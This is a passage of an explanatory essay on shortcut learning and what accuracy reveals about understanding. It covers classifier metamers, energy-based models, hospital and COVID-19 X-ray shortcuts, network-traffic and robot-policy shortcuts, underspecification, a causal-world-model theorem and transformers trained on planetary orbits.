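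Simple counting shows that many noise images must produce the same features as a photograph of a cow. AlexNet takes 227 by 227 colour pixels, or 154,587 numbers, and its first fully connected layer has 4,096 features. Matching all 4,096 still leaves about 150,000 ways to vary the image. Nearly all possible images look like noise and almost never occur among photographs, so the training loss does not penalise the network for giving them the same features as cows. Those features might still distinguish any two real photographs very well, which is why a decoder trained on photographs can return a recognisable picture from features that some noise image also produces. The existence of these noise images therefore does not show that the network discards whatever makes a cow look like a cow.

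Networks trained without labels also produced late-layer metamers that were almost unrecognisable. Feather and colleagues tested four such self-supervised networks, which learn by giving similar features to different crops or versions of the same picture. Training on pictures with altered textures, to reduce reliance on texture, made no difference. Adversarial training, in which a network learns from pictures altered slightly to mislead it, made metamers easier to recognise, but they remained far less recognisable than ordinary photographs.

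People found a network's metamers easier to recognise when other networks could also recognise them. This suggests that many of the differences a network ignores are specific to that network and not required by the task. Similarly, one ResNet-18 failed to recognise most of the pixel fragments that Carter and colleagues had selected using another ResNet-18. Metamers are therefore good evidence that a network classifies as cows some things no person would call a cow, but weaker evidence about how much information it retains from real images of cows. *MAME* proposes a way to search for metamers using feedback from human viewers.

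### A density hidden in the class scores

A classifier's outputs can also be read as a model of P(X), at least formally. Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, started from the usual last step of a neural classifier. The network computes a score f(x,y) for each class and turns the scores into probabilities:

P(y|x) = exp f(x,y) / Σ exp f(x,y′), summed over all classes y′

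They proposed using the same scores to define a joint distribution:

P(x,y) = exp f(x,y) / Z

Z is a single constant that makes the probabilities of all possible pairs of picture and label add up to one. Adding up the classes gives a distribution over pictures:

P(x) = Σ exp f(x,y) / Z

This is an energy-based model, in which a picture's energy is minus the logarithm of the sum. Nobody can compute Z for realistic images, because it is a total over every possible picture, but the ratio of two pictures' probabilities does not depend on it. Dividing P(x,y) by P(x) gives back the original class probabilities, so the two readings are consistent.

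Ordinary training does not make this P(x) correct. Suppose the scores for a photograph are 2 for "cow" and 0 for "camel", which gives "cow" a probability of 0.88. Adding 5 to both scores multiplies both exponentials by 148. The probability of "cow" stays at 0.88 because this factor cancels when the exponential for "cow" is divided by the sum of the two. But the sum itself rises from 8.4 to 1,245, so the photograph is now 148 times as probable relative to the others.

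The added amount can be different for every picture. Let q(x) be any distribution over pictures that never gives a probability of exactly zero, and add

g(x) = log q(x) − log Σ exp f(x,y)

to every class score. The new P(x) is exactly q(x), while P(y|x) stays the same for every picture. One set of label probabilities is therefore compatible with a distribution in which photographs are common and with one in which nearly everything is static. Cross-entropy gives all these versions the same loss, just as the factorisation argument implies.

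The gradients also show this. If the animal in the photograph above is a cow, cross-entropy pushes the cow score up with a strength of 0.12 and the camel score down with the same strength. These pushes sum to zero, so the loss never directly rewards a higher or lower overall level. A trained network still has some level for each picture, and that level may be related to how familiar the picture is, but only as a by-product of the shared weights and other training choices.

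Grathwohl and colleagues therefore added log P(x) to the training objective. Its gradient raises the summed scores for real pictures and lowers them for pictures to which the model currently assigns high probability. The researchers find these high-probability pictures by starting from random images and repeatedly adjusting the pixels to make them more probable, adding a little noise each time. The resulting model, JEM, could generate recognisable pictures and reached 92.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 95.8% for a standard classifier of the same type. Most of this gap arose because the researchers also removed a component called batch normalisation. That removal alone reduced the standard classifier's accuracy to 93.6%, so learning P(x) lowered it by about another 0.7 points.

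On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, JEM's accuracy was 72.2%, compared with 74.2% for an ordinary classifier of the same design. JEM's confidence matched its accuracy almost perfectly, while the ordinary classifier was very overconfident. Learning about the inputs therefore improved the class probabilities but not the choice of class.

JEM's P(x) was also better than that of earlier models at detecting unfamiliar pictures. For telling CIFAR-10 pictures from house numbers, it had an AUC of 0.67, where chance gives 0.5. Glow, one of the models that assign higher probabilities to house numbers, had an AUC of 0.05. But an ordinary classifier reached 0.93 on the same test using only its highest class probability, which tends to be lower for unfamiliar pictures. It also beat JEM's P(x) on two of the three other sets of unfamiliar pictures and did worse only on celebrity faces.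 A classifier can therefore give useful warnings about unfamiliar inputs without a good model of P(X), provided its highest class probability happens to be lower for those inputs.

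## Shortcuts found in medical imaging and other applied systems

Most of the data sets described so far contain a shortcut that a researcher put there or already knew about. Engineers who build a classifier for practical use must train it on whatever records exist, often without knowing which cues those records contain. The best-documented cases come from chest X-rays, where classifiers often score lower at a new hospital, as they did on the Camelyon17 tissue slides.

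### Pneumonia classifiers that recognised the hospital

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images but only 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images. The researchers trained convolutional networks on images from NIH, Mount Sinai or both, and kept the Indiana images for testing.

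They scored the networks by AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the disease than to a randomly chosen patient without it, counting ties as half.

| Training images | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both, pooled | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
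| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both sources scored 0.931 on new images from those sources and 0.815 in Indiana. But it scored only 0.805 on Mount Sinai patients alone and 0.733 on NIH patients alone, so it ranked patients in Indiana at least as well as patients within either hospital it had learned from. The pooled score was high because the two hospitals had such different rates of pneumonia.

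A model that ignores the X-ray and ranks every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient has an AUC of 0.861 on the pooled test. AUC compares pairs of one sick and one healthy patient. In about 73% of these pairs, the sick patient is from Mount Sinai and the healthy one is from NIH, so the model ranks them correctly. In about 25%, both patients are from the same hospital, and the model gets half credit for a tie. It ranks the remaining 2% incorrectly.

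The pooled score would have misled a hospital that wanted to use the network for screening. Zech and colleagues set the cut-off separately for each test so that the network detected at least 95% of pneumonia cases. It then wrongly flagged 29% of healthy patients in the pooled test and 77% in the Indiana test.

The researchers trained another network to identify the hospital where an X-ray was taken. It was correct for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. One cue was a metal token that technicians place near the patient to mark left or right, but the network could identify the hospital without it. When the researchers divided each NIH image into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% confidence.

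Training and testing in a single hospital does not remove the problem. A network could also identify whether an image came from Mount Sinai's emergency department or its inpatient wards, with no errors on 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the system stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they inspected the images afterwards.

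A network that can identify the hospital may not use this information to diagnose pneumonia. Zech and colleagues tested whether one did by changing only how common pneumonia was at each hospital. They drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5%.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
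| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The networks did better on new patients from the same hospitals as the hospital became a stronger predictor of the diagnosis, but they did not improve on patients from Indiana. This is stronger evidence of a shortcut than the original drop from 0.931 to 0.815, because the hospitals and the number of images stayed the same. It is less certain whether the networks became worse in Indiana, because the Indiana set contains only 39 cases of pneumonia and its scores have wide margins of error.

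### COVID-19 classifiers trained on two sources

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many researchers trained classifiers on positive X-rays from one source and negative X-rays from another, so any consistent difference between the sources predicted the label perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) reproduced this approach in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. They took positive images from a public collection of 408 X-rays, many cropped from scientific publications, and negative images from the NIH collection of 112,120.

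The networks did very well on new images from these sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. The researchers expected networks trained on the Spanish images to do better on images from other places, because the positive and negative Spanish images came from the same region. But these networks too scored well on their own data and poorly on the other set. The negative Spanish images came from one hospital and the positive ones from several, and the two collections covered different periods.

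The researchers used three methods to identify the shortcuts. Maps of the most influential pixels often highlighted the left and right markers, the edges of the image and the diaphragm. An image generator that learned to turn negative X-rays into positive ones changed the markers and borders as well as the lungs. The researchers then edited images by hand. Swapping the markers between one positive and one negative X-ray multiplied the network's odds of COVID-19 for the negative patient by about a million and divided the odds for the positive patient by about 280. Swapping random patches of the same size rarely had as large an effect. Moving a negative patient's shoulders to the top corners of the picture, where they usually appear in the positive images, multiplied the odds by about 700.

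In a statement about the published version of the study, the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) said that the models ignored clinically significant signs. The evidence in the 2020 version is more mixed. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, and DeGrave and colleagues attributed a minority of the performance to real signs of disease.

### Predicting beer drinking from knee X-rays

Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) trained ResNet-18 networks to predict from knee X-rays whether patients drank beer or ate refried beans, which no doctor would expect an X-ray to show. The images came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a large American study. According to Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability*, the AUC was 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans.

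Knee X-rays contain information about where and how technicians took them, but they do not show what people eat or drink. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* explains that models predicting these habits from the images often rely on differences in X-ray equipment or on markers of the clinic. Suppose that 60% of patients at one clinic drink beer and 30% at another of the same size. A model that recognised only the clinic would then reach an AUC of 0.65.

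In this invented case, the network's predictions would be statistically correct. P(beer|X) is higher for images from the first clinic, so a network trained to estimate it should use the clinic. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* (2026) argues that a model with any real understanding could not have predicted diet from knees. But someone who understood both knees and the study's clinics could make the same predictions. The experiment demonstrates that we can't tell from a score well above chance whether a classifier found anything medically meaningful.

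This matters most when the label could plausibly be predicted from the image. If the researchers had predicted future knee pain with an AUC of 0.73, many readers would have assumed the network had found an early sign of joint damage. The beer result shows that a network can reach the same score without any such sign. According to Health Imaging, the team therefore argued that a medical discovery requires much more proof than a correlation found by a network.

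Removing the shortcuts one at a time did not solve the problem. According to Dartmouth Health, when the researchers prevented a network from using one cue, it learned another that it had previously ignored. One would expect this from gradient starvation, where a strong cue slows the learning of weaker ones until someone removes it. The networks could also predict the year an X-ray was taken, though the researchers noted that a network may not use such a cue for other tasks.

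### What a test at another hospital can miss

A classifier that uses only signs of disease can also do worse at a new hospital. Suppose it detects 95% of severe cases and 60% of mild ones. If 80% of the cases at the first hospital are severe, it detects 88% of all cases there. At a hospital where only 40% are severe, it detects 74%, although it does just as well on each kind of case.

Patients can differ greatly between datasets. *Simplifying Knee OA Prognosis* (2025) describes a model for predicting the course of arthritis, developed with data from the Osteoarthritis Initiative. The average age of patients was 60.6 in its internal test and 71.4 in its external test. In Zech and colleagues' study, most Mount Sinai images came from inpatients who were too ill to travel to the radiology department, while all the Indiana patients were outpatients.

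Hospitals may also use different standards for labels. The program that labelled the Mount Sinai images counted a case as positive if the radiologist's report mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than the other two sources used. DeGrave and colleagues checked for a similar problem, because some Spanish patients had a positive laboratory test but no visible signs of COVID-19 in their X-rays. When they counted an image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of the disease, the gap remained. It also remained with simpler models, so a shortcut is the most likely explanation in their case.

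A classifier's score can fall even when the hospital stays the same. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, tested a COVID-19 classifier on two sets of patients from one institution. Its AUC was 0.76 on the first set, which ended in February 2021, and 0.67 on the second, which continued until January 2022. Differences in the patients, the disease or the equipment could have contributed to the drop, as could the way the data was divided, so these two scores are not enough to identify a shortcut.

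A shortcut may also work at both hospitals, in which case testing at the second one can fail to reveal it. DeGrave and colleagues found that patient position differed between positive and negative images in both of their data sets. Networks could also recognise a patient's sex at new hospitals. If more men than women have the disease everywhere, a classifier could improve its predictions by recognising men, without detecting any sign of illness.

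Zech and colleagues give an example that could do more harm. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube in the chest, so many X-rays labelled as showing a collapsed lung also show the tube. A classifier that detects tubes might score well at any hospital that labels its past images the same way. But it would be little use in an emergency department, where the patients who most need a diagnosis do not yet have a tube.

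Masking part of the image can reveal shortcuts that work at several hospitals, but it can miss others. *Mask of Truth* (2025) found strong evidence of shortcut learning in chest X-ray classifiers by comparing their scores with different regions masked. The same comparison showed no sign of it in classifiers that detect glaucoma from eye photographs, although other tests suggested that shortcuts might be present. A classifier can also use the right region but the wrong feature within it, and masking the whole region would not reveal this.

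### Encrypted network traffic

Network operators use classifiers to tell which application produced a stream of data or whether malware did. Encryption hides the content, so the classifier has to use what remains visible, including the packet headers, which contain addresses and other delivery information. These headers may also reflect how researchers collected the data. If the researchers recorded an application's traffic on one device that always connected to the same server, the server's address would identify the application in that data set but perhaps not elsewhere.

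In *Bias in the Shadows*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) examined 19 public data sets for header fields closely associated with the labels. They then measured accuracy on six of the data sets with particular fields intact or masked. The table shows the results for NetMamba, a pretrained neural network, when they replaced fields with zeros.

| Data set and task | All fields | Addresses and ports masked | Sequence numbers masked |
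|---|---|---|---|
| CrossNet2021 (applications) | 94.7% | 92.1% | 93.6% |
| CSTNET-TLS1.3 (applications) | 98.9% | 97.3% | 98.3% |
| ISCXVPN2016 (VPN traffic) | 88.5% | 83.1% | 88.4% |
| SurfsharkVPN (VPN traffic) | 96.2% | 94.1% | 85.7% |
| USTC-TFC2016 (malware) | 98.0% | 96.6% | 98.6% |
| Ransomware (malware) | 39.1% | 28.7% | 41.4% |

Masking addresses and ports always reduced accuracy, usually by one to five points. Masking other suspected shortcuts sometimes raised accuracy. The small drops do not prove that the classifiers had learned how the applications behave, because several fields may contain the same information about how the data were collected.

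The result for Surfshark traffic is better evidence that the network relied on a particular cue. Sequence numbers track the data sent over a connection. Their starting values are unrelated to the application, but the differences between them reflect packet length, which may be useful. When Wang and colleagues replaced the raw numbers with these differences, accuracy was still only 87.0%, so the network had probably been using the raw values. A decision tree lost only 1.4 points when they masked the sequence numbers entirely, which suggests that the other fields contained nearly enough information.

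Wang and colleagues compared traffic from the same applications on a fast, stable connection and on a slow one that lost packets. The window size, which records how much data a device is ready to receive, had a very different distribution on the two connections, while packet length hardly changed. A classifier that relied on window size would therefore probably fail on a different connection, but Wang and colleagues did not report how accurate a classifier was after moving to a different network.

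### Robots that ignored the instruction

A robot policy is a model that chooses a robot's movements from camera images and a written instruction. Like a classifier, it learns a conditional distribution, in this case the probability of each action given the image and the instruction. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) tested three policies trained on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million robot demonstrations from many laboratories. In a simulator, all three policies consistently picked up a Coke can when told to put a spoon on a towel.

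Both tasks were in the training data, but they came from different laboratories with different scenes. The researchers suggest that the policies recognised the laboratory from the image and performed a task from that laboratory, regardless of the instruction. They could not identify which visual details the policies used.

A smaller experiment by Xing and colleagues, using a real robot arm, made the cause clearer. They further trained π0, a policy pretrained on large robot data sets, on two tasks, each filmed from a different camera position. When they paired the first camera position with the second instruction, the robot performed the first task. Across new combinations of camera position and instruction, it succeeded 20% of the time. After they added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both positions, success on the new combinations rose to 75%, and the robot no longer chose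 a task by camera position. Using a model to generate images from the missing viewpoints raised success from 20% to 55%.

Xing and colleagues also derived how strongly viewpoint and task are linked when a collection combines two data sets that share neither viewpoints nor tasks. They used normalised mutual information, which is 1 if each variable determines the other and 0 if they are independent:

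normalised information = 4 / (C + 4)

C is the total variety of tasks and viewpoints within the two data sets, measured in bits. If each data set has one task and one viewpoint, C is 0 and the result is 1. If each has four equally common tasks and four equally common viewpoints, C is 8 and the result is 0.33.

This lower value can be misleading, because the viewpoint still shows with certainty which data set an image came from and so still provides one bit of information about the task. Added variety only makes that bit a smaller share of the total. Sharing a task between the data sets does reduce the information. If half of the demonstrations from each camera position show the third object, the viewpoint provides only half a bit.

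In simulations, more variety usually reduced reliance on the shortcut but could also increase it. When the researchers increased the number of viewpoints from two to ten by giving each task its own viewpoint, one policy's success on new combinations fell to zero.

### How common these failures are

Some classifiers keep nearly all of their accuracy on new patients. *Diagnosis and detection of pneumonia using weak-label based on X-ray images* (2023) reports an AUC of 0.9949 for a pneumonia classifier and 0.9835 on a second group of patients. This is a small decline, with the share of patient pairs ranked wrongly rising from 0.5% to 1.7%. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Detection of Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs* (2022) tested a commercial product on 948 emergency patients with shortness of breath and found an AUC of 0.923. This is a good result in realistic conditions, but we would need the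 developer's own score to tell whether accuracy had fallen.

The number of published cases doesn't show how common shortcut failures are, because those cases are not a random sample of classifiers. DeGrave and colleagues chose a type of training data in which shortcuts were especially likely, and Hill and colleagues chose labels that made a medical explanation implausible. Both choices were sensible ways to study the problem, but they favored finding shortcuts. Selection can also hide failures, since a company that finds a large drop in performance at a new hospital may abandon the product without publishing the result.

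Published trials often give too little detail for outsiders to look for shortcuts. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* cites a review of 41 randomised trials of machine learning, only 7% of which gave details of the systems' errors. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) cites a review that found a lack of clinically useful COVID-19 imaging models a year into the pandemic, and names shortcut learning as a major reason. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) states that very few of the many models developed during the pandemic did well in real clinical tests. These last two papers cover one unusually hurried field and do not give a failure rate for medical classifiers in general.

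## What accuracy can show about understanding

A test score favours one explanation of a classifier's success only if the rival explanations predict different scores. Suppose an engineer wants to know whether a network recognises cows by the animal, which is the core feature, or by the grass, which is a shortcut. Bayes' rule for two rival hypotheses is

odds after the test = odds before the test × P(result | core feature) / P(result | shortcut)

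If a network of either kind would get 95% of ordinary photographs right, a score of 95% is equally probable under both hypotheses. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the score does not change the odds, even if the test contains a million photographs. The engineer could learn more from the photographs the network got wrong, but the score does not show which ones those were.

Photographs with the shortcut reversed, such as cows on sand and camels on grass, are far more informative. Suppose a network labels each one correctly with probability 0.95 if it uses the animal and 0.05 if it uses the background. One correct answer multiplies the odds that it uses the animal by 0.95/0.05, or 19, and three out of three multiply them by 19³, or 6,859. An engineer who initially thought the network was 100 times more likely to use the background would now favour the animal by about 69 to 1. If the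 network got one of the three wrong, the odds would rise by a factor of only 19.

This calculation assumes that the three photographs are independent. Three frames of the same cow on the same beach would provide little more evidence than one. The calculation also compares only two hypotheses. Suppose most of the cow pictures came from an agency that prints its logo in the corner, and the reversed pictures carry the same logo. A network that relied on the logo would label all three photographs correctly, so the odds between the logo and the animal would not change. The three correct answers rule out only the shortcut that the engineer reversed. They are also weak evidence against the possibility that the network combines cues. If a network that combines cues labels 70% of the reversed photographs correctly, three correct answers favour the core feature over the combination by a factor of 2.5.

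Ordinary accuracy is informative when it exceeds what a shortcut could achieve. If the background matches the animal in only 80% of photographs, 95 correct answers out of 100 are about 12,000 times as likely from a classifier that uses the core feature as from one that uses the background. Similarly, RoBERTa scored 91% on complete sentence pairs but only 70% from the hypothesis alone, which was some evidence that it used the premise.

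In *The mirage of visual understanding in current frontier models*, Marcus cited the language model that topped a chest X-ray benchmark without images as a sign that something is "deeply wrong". That result makes a high score on the benchmark poor evidence of visual understanding, because a model can get one without seeing the images.

### Models with the same score

Training the same network twice can produce two models that score equally well but use different cues. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that do about equally well on held-out data from the training source. Engineers who judge these models only by their held-out scores choose among them arbitrarily, even when one has learned the right structure.

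D'Amour and colleagues compare this to a set of linear equations with more unknowns than equations. Suppose cues A and B are each +1 or −1 and always equal the label in the training and test data. A model that computes wA + vB reproduces the label whenever w + v = 1, so weights of 0.8 and 0.2 give the same outputs as weights of 0.3 and 0.7. If B later reverses, the first model outputs 0.6 times the label, which always has the right sign, while the second outputs −0.4 times the label, which always has the wrong sign.

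D'Amour and colleagues call other failures structural, meaning that the most accurate model for the training distribution has to use the shortcut. Their example is a skin-lesion classifier that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks improved predictions on those photographs, perhaps because the doctors knew things the photographs did not show. But the marks would be missing if a clinic used the classifier before a doctor had examined the patient. Colored MNIST, with its deliberately wrong labels, is also structural, whereas Puli and colleagues' linear problem is underspecified, since the core feature alone is enough to predict the label.

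Retraining can help tell these failures apart. Engineers train several copies of a network that differ only in the random seed, which determines things like the starting weights, and give each copy a stress test, which checks one particular behaviour. The copies should all fail in much the same way if the failure is structural, but copies with nearly the same ordinary accuracy may get very different results if the procedure is underspecified. D'Amour and colleagues found evidence of underspecification in every application they examined, including computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records.

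However, similar results from every copy do not prove that the data required the shortcut. Any one of 50 cues would have been enough for Shah and colleagues' networks, but the training method consistently led them to use the simplest.

The stress tests that D'Amour and colleagues describe take several forms. Engineers can compare accuracy across subgroups, as with worst-group accuracy, or test the classifier on data from a different source, as Zech and colleagues did with the Indiana hospitals. They can also alter individual inputs and check whether the output changes as it should, as Srikanth and Rudinger did with edited premises. Because of underspecification, a classifier that passes any of these tests may fail it after engineers retrain it with a new seed, so they would have to test it again.

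### A theorem about agents that adapt

Reversing one shortcut at a time raises the question of how many changes a model must handle before its success proves that it has learned how the data arise. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, answered this question for an ideal case. Their theorem is about agents, which use observations to choose a decision, aiming to maximize a score called utility. A classifier is an agent in this sense if its decision is the label it assigns and its utility is the negative of its loss. An agent's regret is the gap between its expected utility and the best achievable expected utility.

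Richens and Everitt prove that an agent with low regret under a large enough set of shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of the data-generating process. If the regret is zero, someone who knows the utility function can use the agent's decisions alone to reconstruct the causal links among all the variables that affect the utility, along with their joint distribution. If the regret is small, errors in the reconstructed probabilities grow in proportion to the regret, and weak causal links may be impossible to detect. They also prove the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find low-regret decisions.

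The result depends on several conditions:

- The agent must do well under every mixture of local interventions on the environment's variables, including variables it cannot observe. A local intervention changes a variable by a rule that ignores the other variables, such as setting it to a fixed value. A mixture applies each of several interventions with a given probability.
- The agent's decision must not influence the parts of the environment that determine its utility. Ordinary classification meets this condition, because labelling a photograph does not change the animal.
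- No single decision rule may be the best one for every distribution. Otherwise, the agent could use that rule everywhere without knowing anything about the environment.
- The theorem holds for almost all environments. The exceptions are finely tuned cases, for example one where a variable changes how widely the utility varies but never its average.

The agent is told which shift has occurred but cannot retrain. Richens and Everitt chose this version because it is easier than an unannounced shift, so any knowledge the agent needs here is also necessary in the harder case.

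### How decisions reveal a causal model

The proof recovers probabilities from the points where the agent's best decision changes. Suppose an agent must guess whether a patient is infected and receives 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. The agent sees only a description of the shift. An examiner wants to find r, the probability that a patient is infected after taking a certain drug.

1. The examiner considers giving every patient the drug. If r is below one half, the best answer is "healthy".
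2. The examiner considers infecting every patient. The best answer is now "infected".
3. The examiner mixes the two, giving a patient the drug with probability q and infecting the patient with probability 1 − q.

The probability of infection under the mixture is qr + (1 − q). The best answer changes when this equals one half, which happens at

q = 0.5 / (1 − r)

If the agent switches from "infected" to "healthy" at q = 0.625, r must be 0.2. The examiner can repeat the procedure with the drug withheld. If the agent now switches at q = 0.833, the probability of infection without the drug is 0.4. The examiner has learned, without any patient records, that the drug halves the risk, because the agent needed this information to switch at the right points. The full proof repeats this for every variable while holding the others fixed, which gives both the causal links and the probabilities.

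Richens and Everitt tried the method on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with two hidden variables, and measured how errors in the reconstructed model depended on the agent's regret.

The theorem is compatible with the proof that a classifier can leave out P(X), because that proof covers performance on one distribution, while the theorem covers performance on all of them. If the label causes the input, an agent that handled every shift optimally would have learned P(X,Y) and that Y causes X. Engineers generally can't determine the direction of causation using data from a single distribution, so training on such data can't guarantee this robustness unless they make further assumptions.

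"Learned" also has a narrow meaning here. Richens and Everitt show that the agent's decisions across all the shifts contain the same information as a causal model, but they do not show how the agent stores it. An enormous table listing the best decision for every shift would satisfy the theorem without containing anything that looked like a diagram of causes and effects.

### How far real tests fall short

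Applying the theorem to a real classifier would require tests on far more shifts than anyone has tried. A variable with two values has four local interventions: leaving it alone, swapping its values, always setting it to 0, and always setting it to 1. Ten such variables have 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations of interventions, and any two combinations can be mixed in any proportion. The proof does not need all of them, but it needs interventions on each variable. Zech and colleagues had one outside source of X-rays, and Srikanth and Rudinger changed only the premise. Some interventions, such as infecting every patient, are possible only in a simulation.

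An ordinary classifier also fails the theorem's conditions because it receives a photograph but no description of the shift, so it gives the same photograph the same label under every distribution. The theorem requires a task where no single rule is always best. For example, if an animal is too blurred to identify, the best answer depends on whether cows or camels are more common at that location. A classifier with a fixed rule must get this wrong in some places, however good its features are. It would need information about the location or a way to infer it.

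Richens and Everitt expect that agents robust to fewer shifts still learn some causal knowledge, but their theorem does not establish how much. They also expect the result to extend to agents whose actions change the environment, and *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites later work on that case. They summarise their position as "no competence without understanding", where understanding means having a causal model and competence means robustness to a very wide range of changes. High accuracy on held-out data from the training source is not competence in this sense, so the theorem gives no grounds for inferring a causal model from it.

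### Predicting orbits without Newtonian mechanics

A model that predicts its inputs can also be accurate without learning the process that produced them. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested this with planetary orbits because physicists already know the mechanism. According to MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, success in such cases would justify more faith in predictions where nobody knows the truth.

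The researchers used Newton's laws to simulate 10 million solar systems with one to ten planets each. They recorded the positions at regular intervals, converted every coordinate into one of 7,000 tokens, and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the next token. Its predictions for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

In Newtonian mechanics, the masses, relative positions and relative velocities determine what happens next. Vafa and colleagues call these quantities the state. To test whether the transformer organised orbits by their state, they created 100 small data sets in which the answer was a simple function of the state, and trained a separate copy of the transformer on each. They then compared the copies' predictions for other orbits. A model that relied on the state should treat orbits with similar states similarly, but the transformer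 often did not. It could give quite different predictions for two orbits in nearly the same state, and almost the same prediction for orbits in very different states.

The researchers also trained the transformer to predict gravitational force. They gave it 1% of the true force vectors for our solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly. They then trained it to predict the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems and applied symbolic regression, a method that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers, to its predictions. This produced a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. None was Newton's law, which makes the force proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. One formula made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which does not include the distance. When the researchers applied symbolic regression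 to the predictions of a comparison model that received the true state, it produced Newton's law every time.

Vafa and colleagues found a similar result with the board game Othello. They trained several kinds of network to predict the next move in a game from the earlier ones, and the networks' preferred moves were legal at least about 90% of the time. But when the researchers then trained the networks on small new tasks that depended on the board, the networks often gave different answers for sequences of moves that led to the same board. On a measure of how consistent these answers were, where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, the pretrained transformer scored 0.70 and a transformer that started with random weights scored 0.71.

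The researchers then trained a network to reconstruct the board. The reconstructed boards often contained errors, but their legal moves frequently matched those of the true board. The network had kept the differences between boards that affected which moves were legal and lost others, much as a classifier can keep only the information that affects the label.

Richens and Everitt discuss an earlier experiment that seems to conflict with this. Researchers used a linear probe to read the Othello board from a network's internal features. When they changed those features, the predicted moves changed to suit the new board. Both findings can be true, because a network may represent the board and still not rely on it when learning something new. Last-layer retraining similarly showed that a classifier can have features it doesn't use.

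### Objections to the orbit experiment

A planet's path around a much heavier star hardly depends on the planet's own mass, but the force on it does, so nobody could work out that force exactly from the path. This weakens the symbolic regression result. The poor force vectors for our solar system are harder to dismiss, because Vafa and colleagues rescaled the forces for each planet, which removes the effect of its mass. They also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both bodies move noticeably. Symbolic regression still gave a wrong law, in which the force fell exponentially with distance.

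However, symbolic regression returns a formula for any set of numbers, so inaccurate predictions would produce nonsensical formulas even if they followed no law. The strange formulas therefore do not show that the transformer was using strange laws. The better-supported conclusion is that training on orbits had not given it a usable idea of force.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attributed the failure partly to the tokens. Neighbouring positions received unrelated tokens, so the transformer had to learn from scratch which of the 7,000 tokens stood for nearby positions. A linear probe of the token features in Vafa and colleagues' trained model recovered the coordinates with an R² of only 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as a blurred cloud. Because the model did not represent distance accurately, it had little chance of representing a force that depends on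 distance.

They then trained transformers on the coordinates themselves, adding noise to the earlier positions so that small errors would not accumulate. This improved the predictions, but the transformer represented force precisely only when its input was limited to the last two positions, not when it included a long stretch of the orbit. The table shows how accurately, measured by R², linear probes could read the force and the shape of the orbit from the transformers.

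| Positions the model could see | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

A rough version of Newton's equation explains the top row. Over a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

When the transformer has only two positions, acceleration is the only quantity missing from this equation, and acceleration is proportional to the force. With 100 positions, the transformer could fit an ellipse to the orbit and continue the curve, as Johannes Kepler did before Newton explained why planets move in ellipses.

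The transformers that saw more positions predicted orbits more accurately, because a whole curve is less sensitive to noise than two points are. But those that saw fewer positions represented force more precisely, so an engineer who chose by accuracy would have rejected them.

In *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, Liu argues that world models are not unique. A person can predict where a ball will land without knowing Newton's equations, and we would not usually say that person has no model of how balls move. On this account, Vafa and colleagues looked for Newton's model and missed Kepler's. They acknowledge that their method can only test for a world model that the researcher specifies beforehand.

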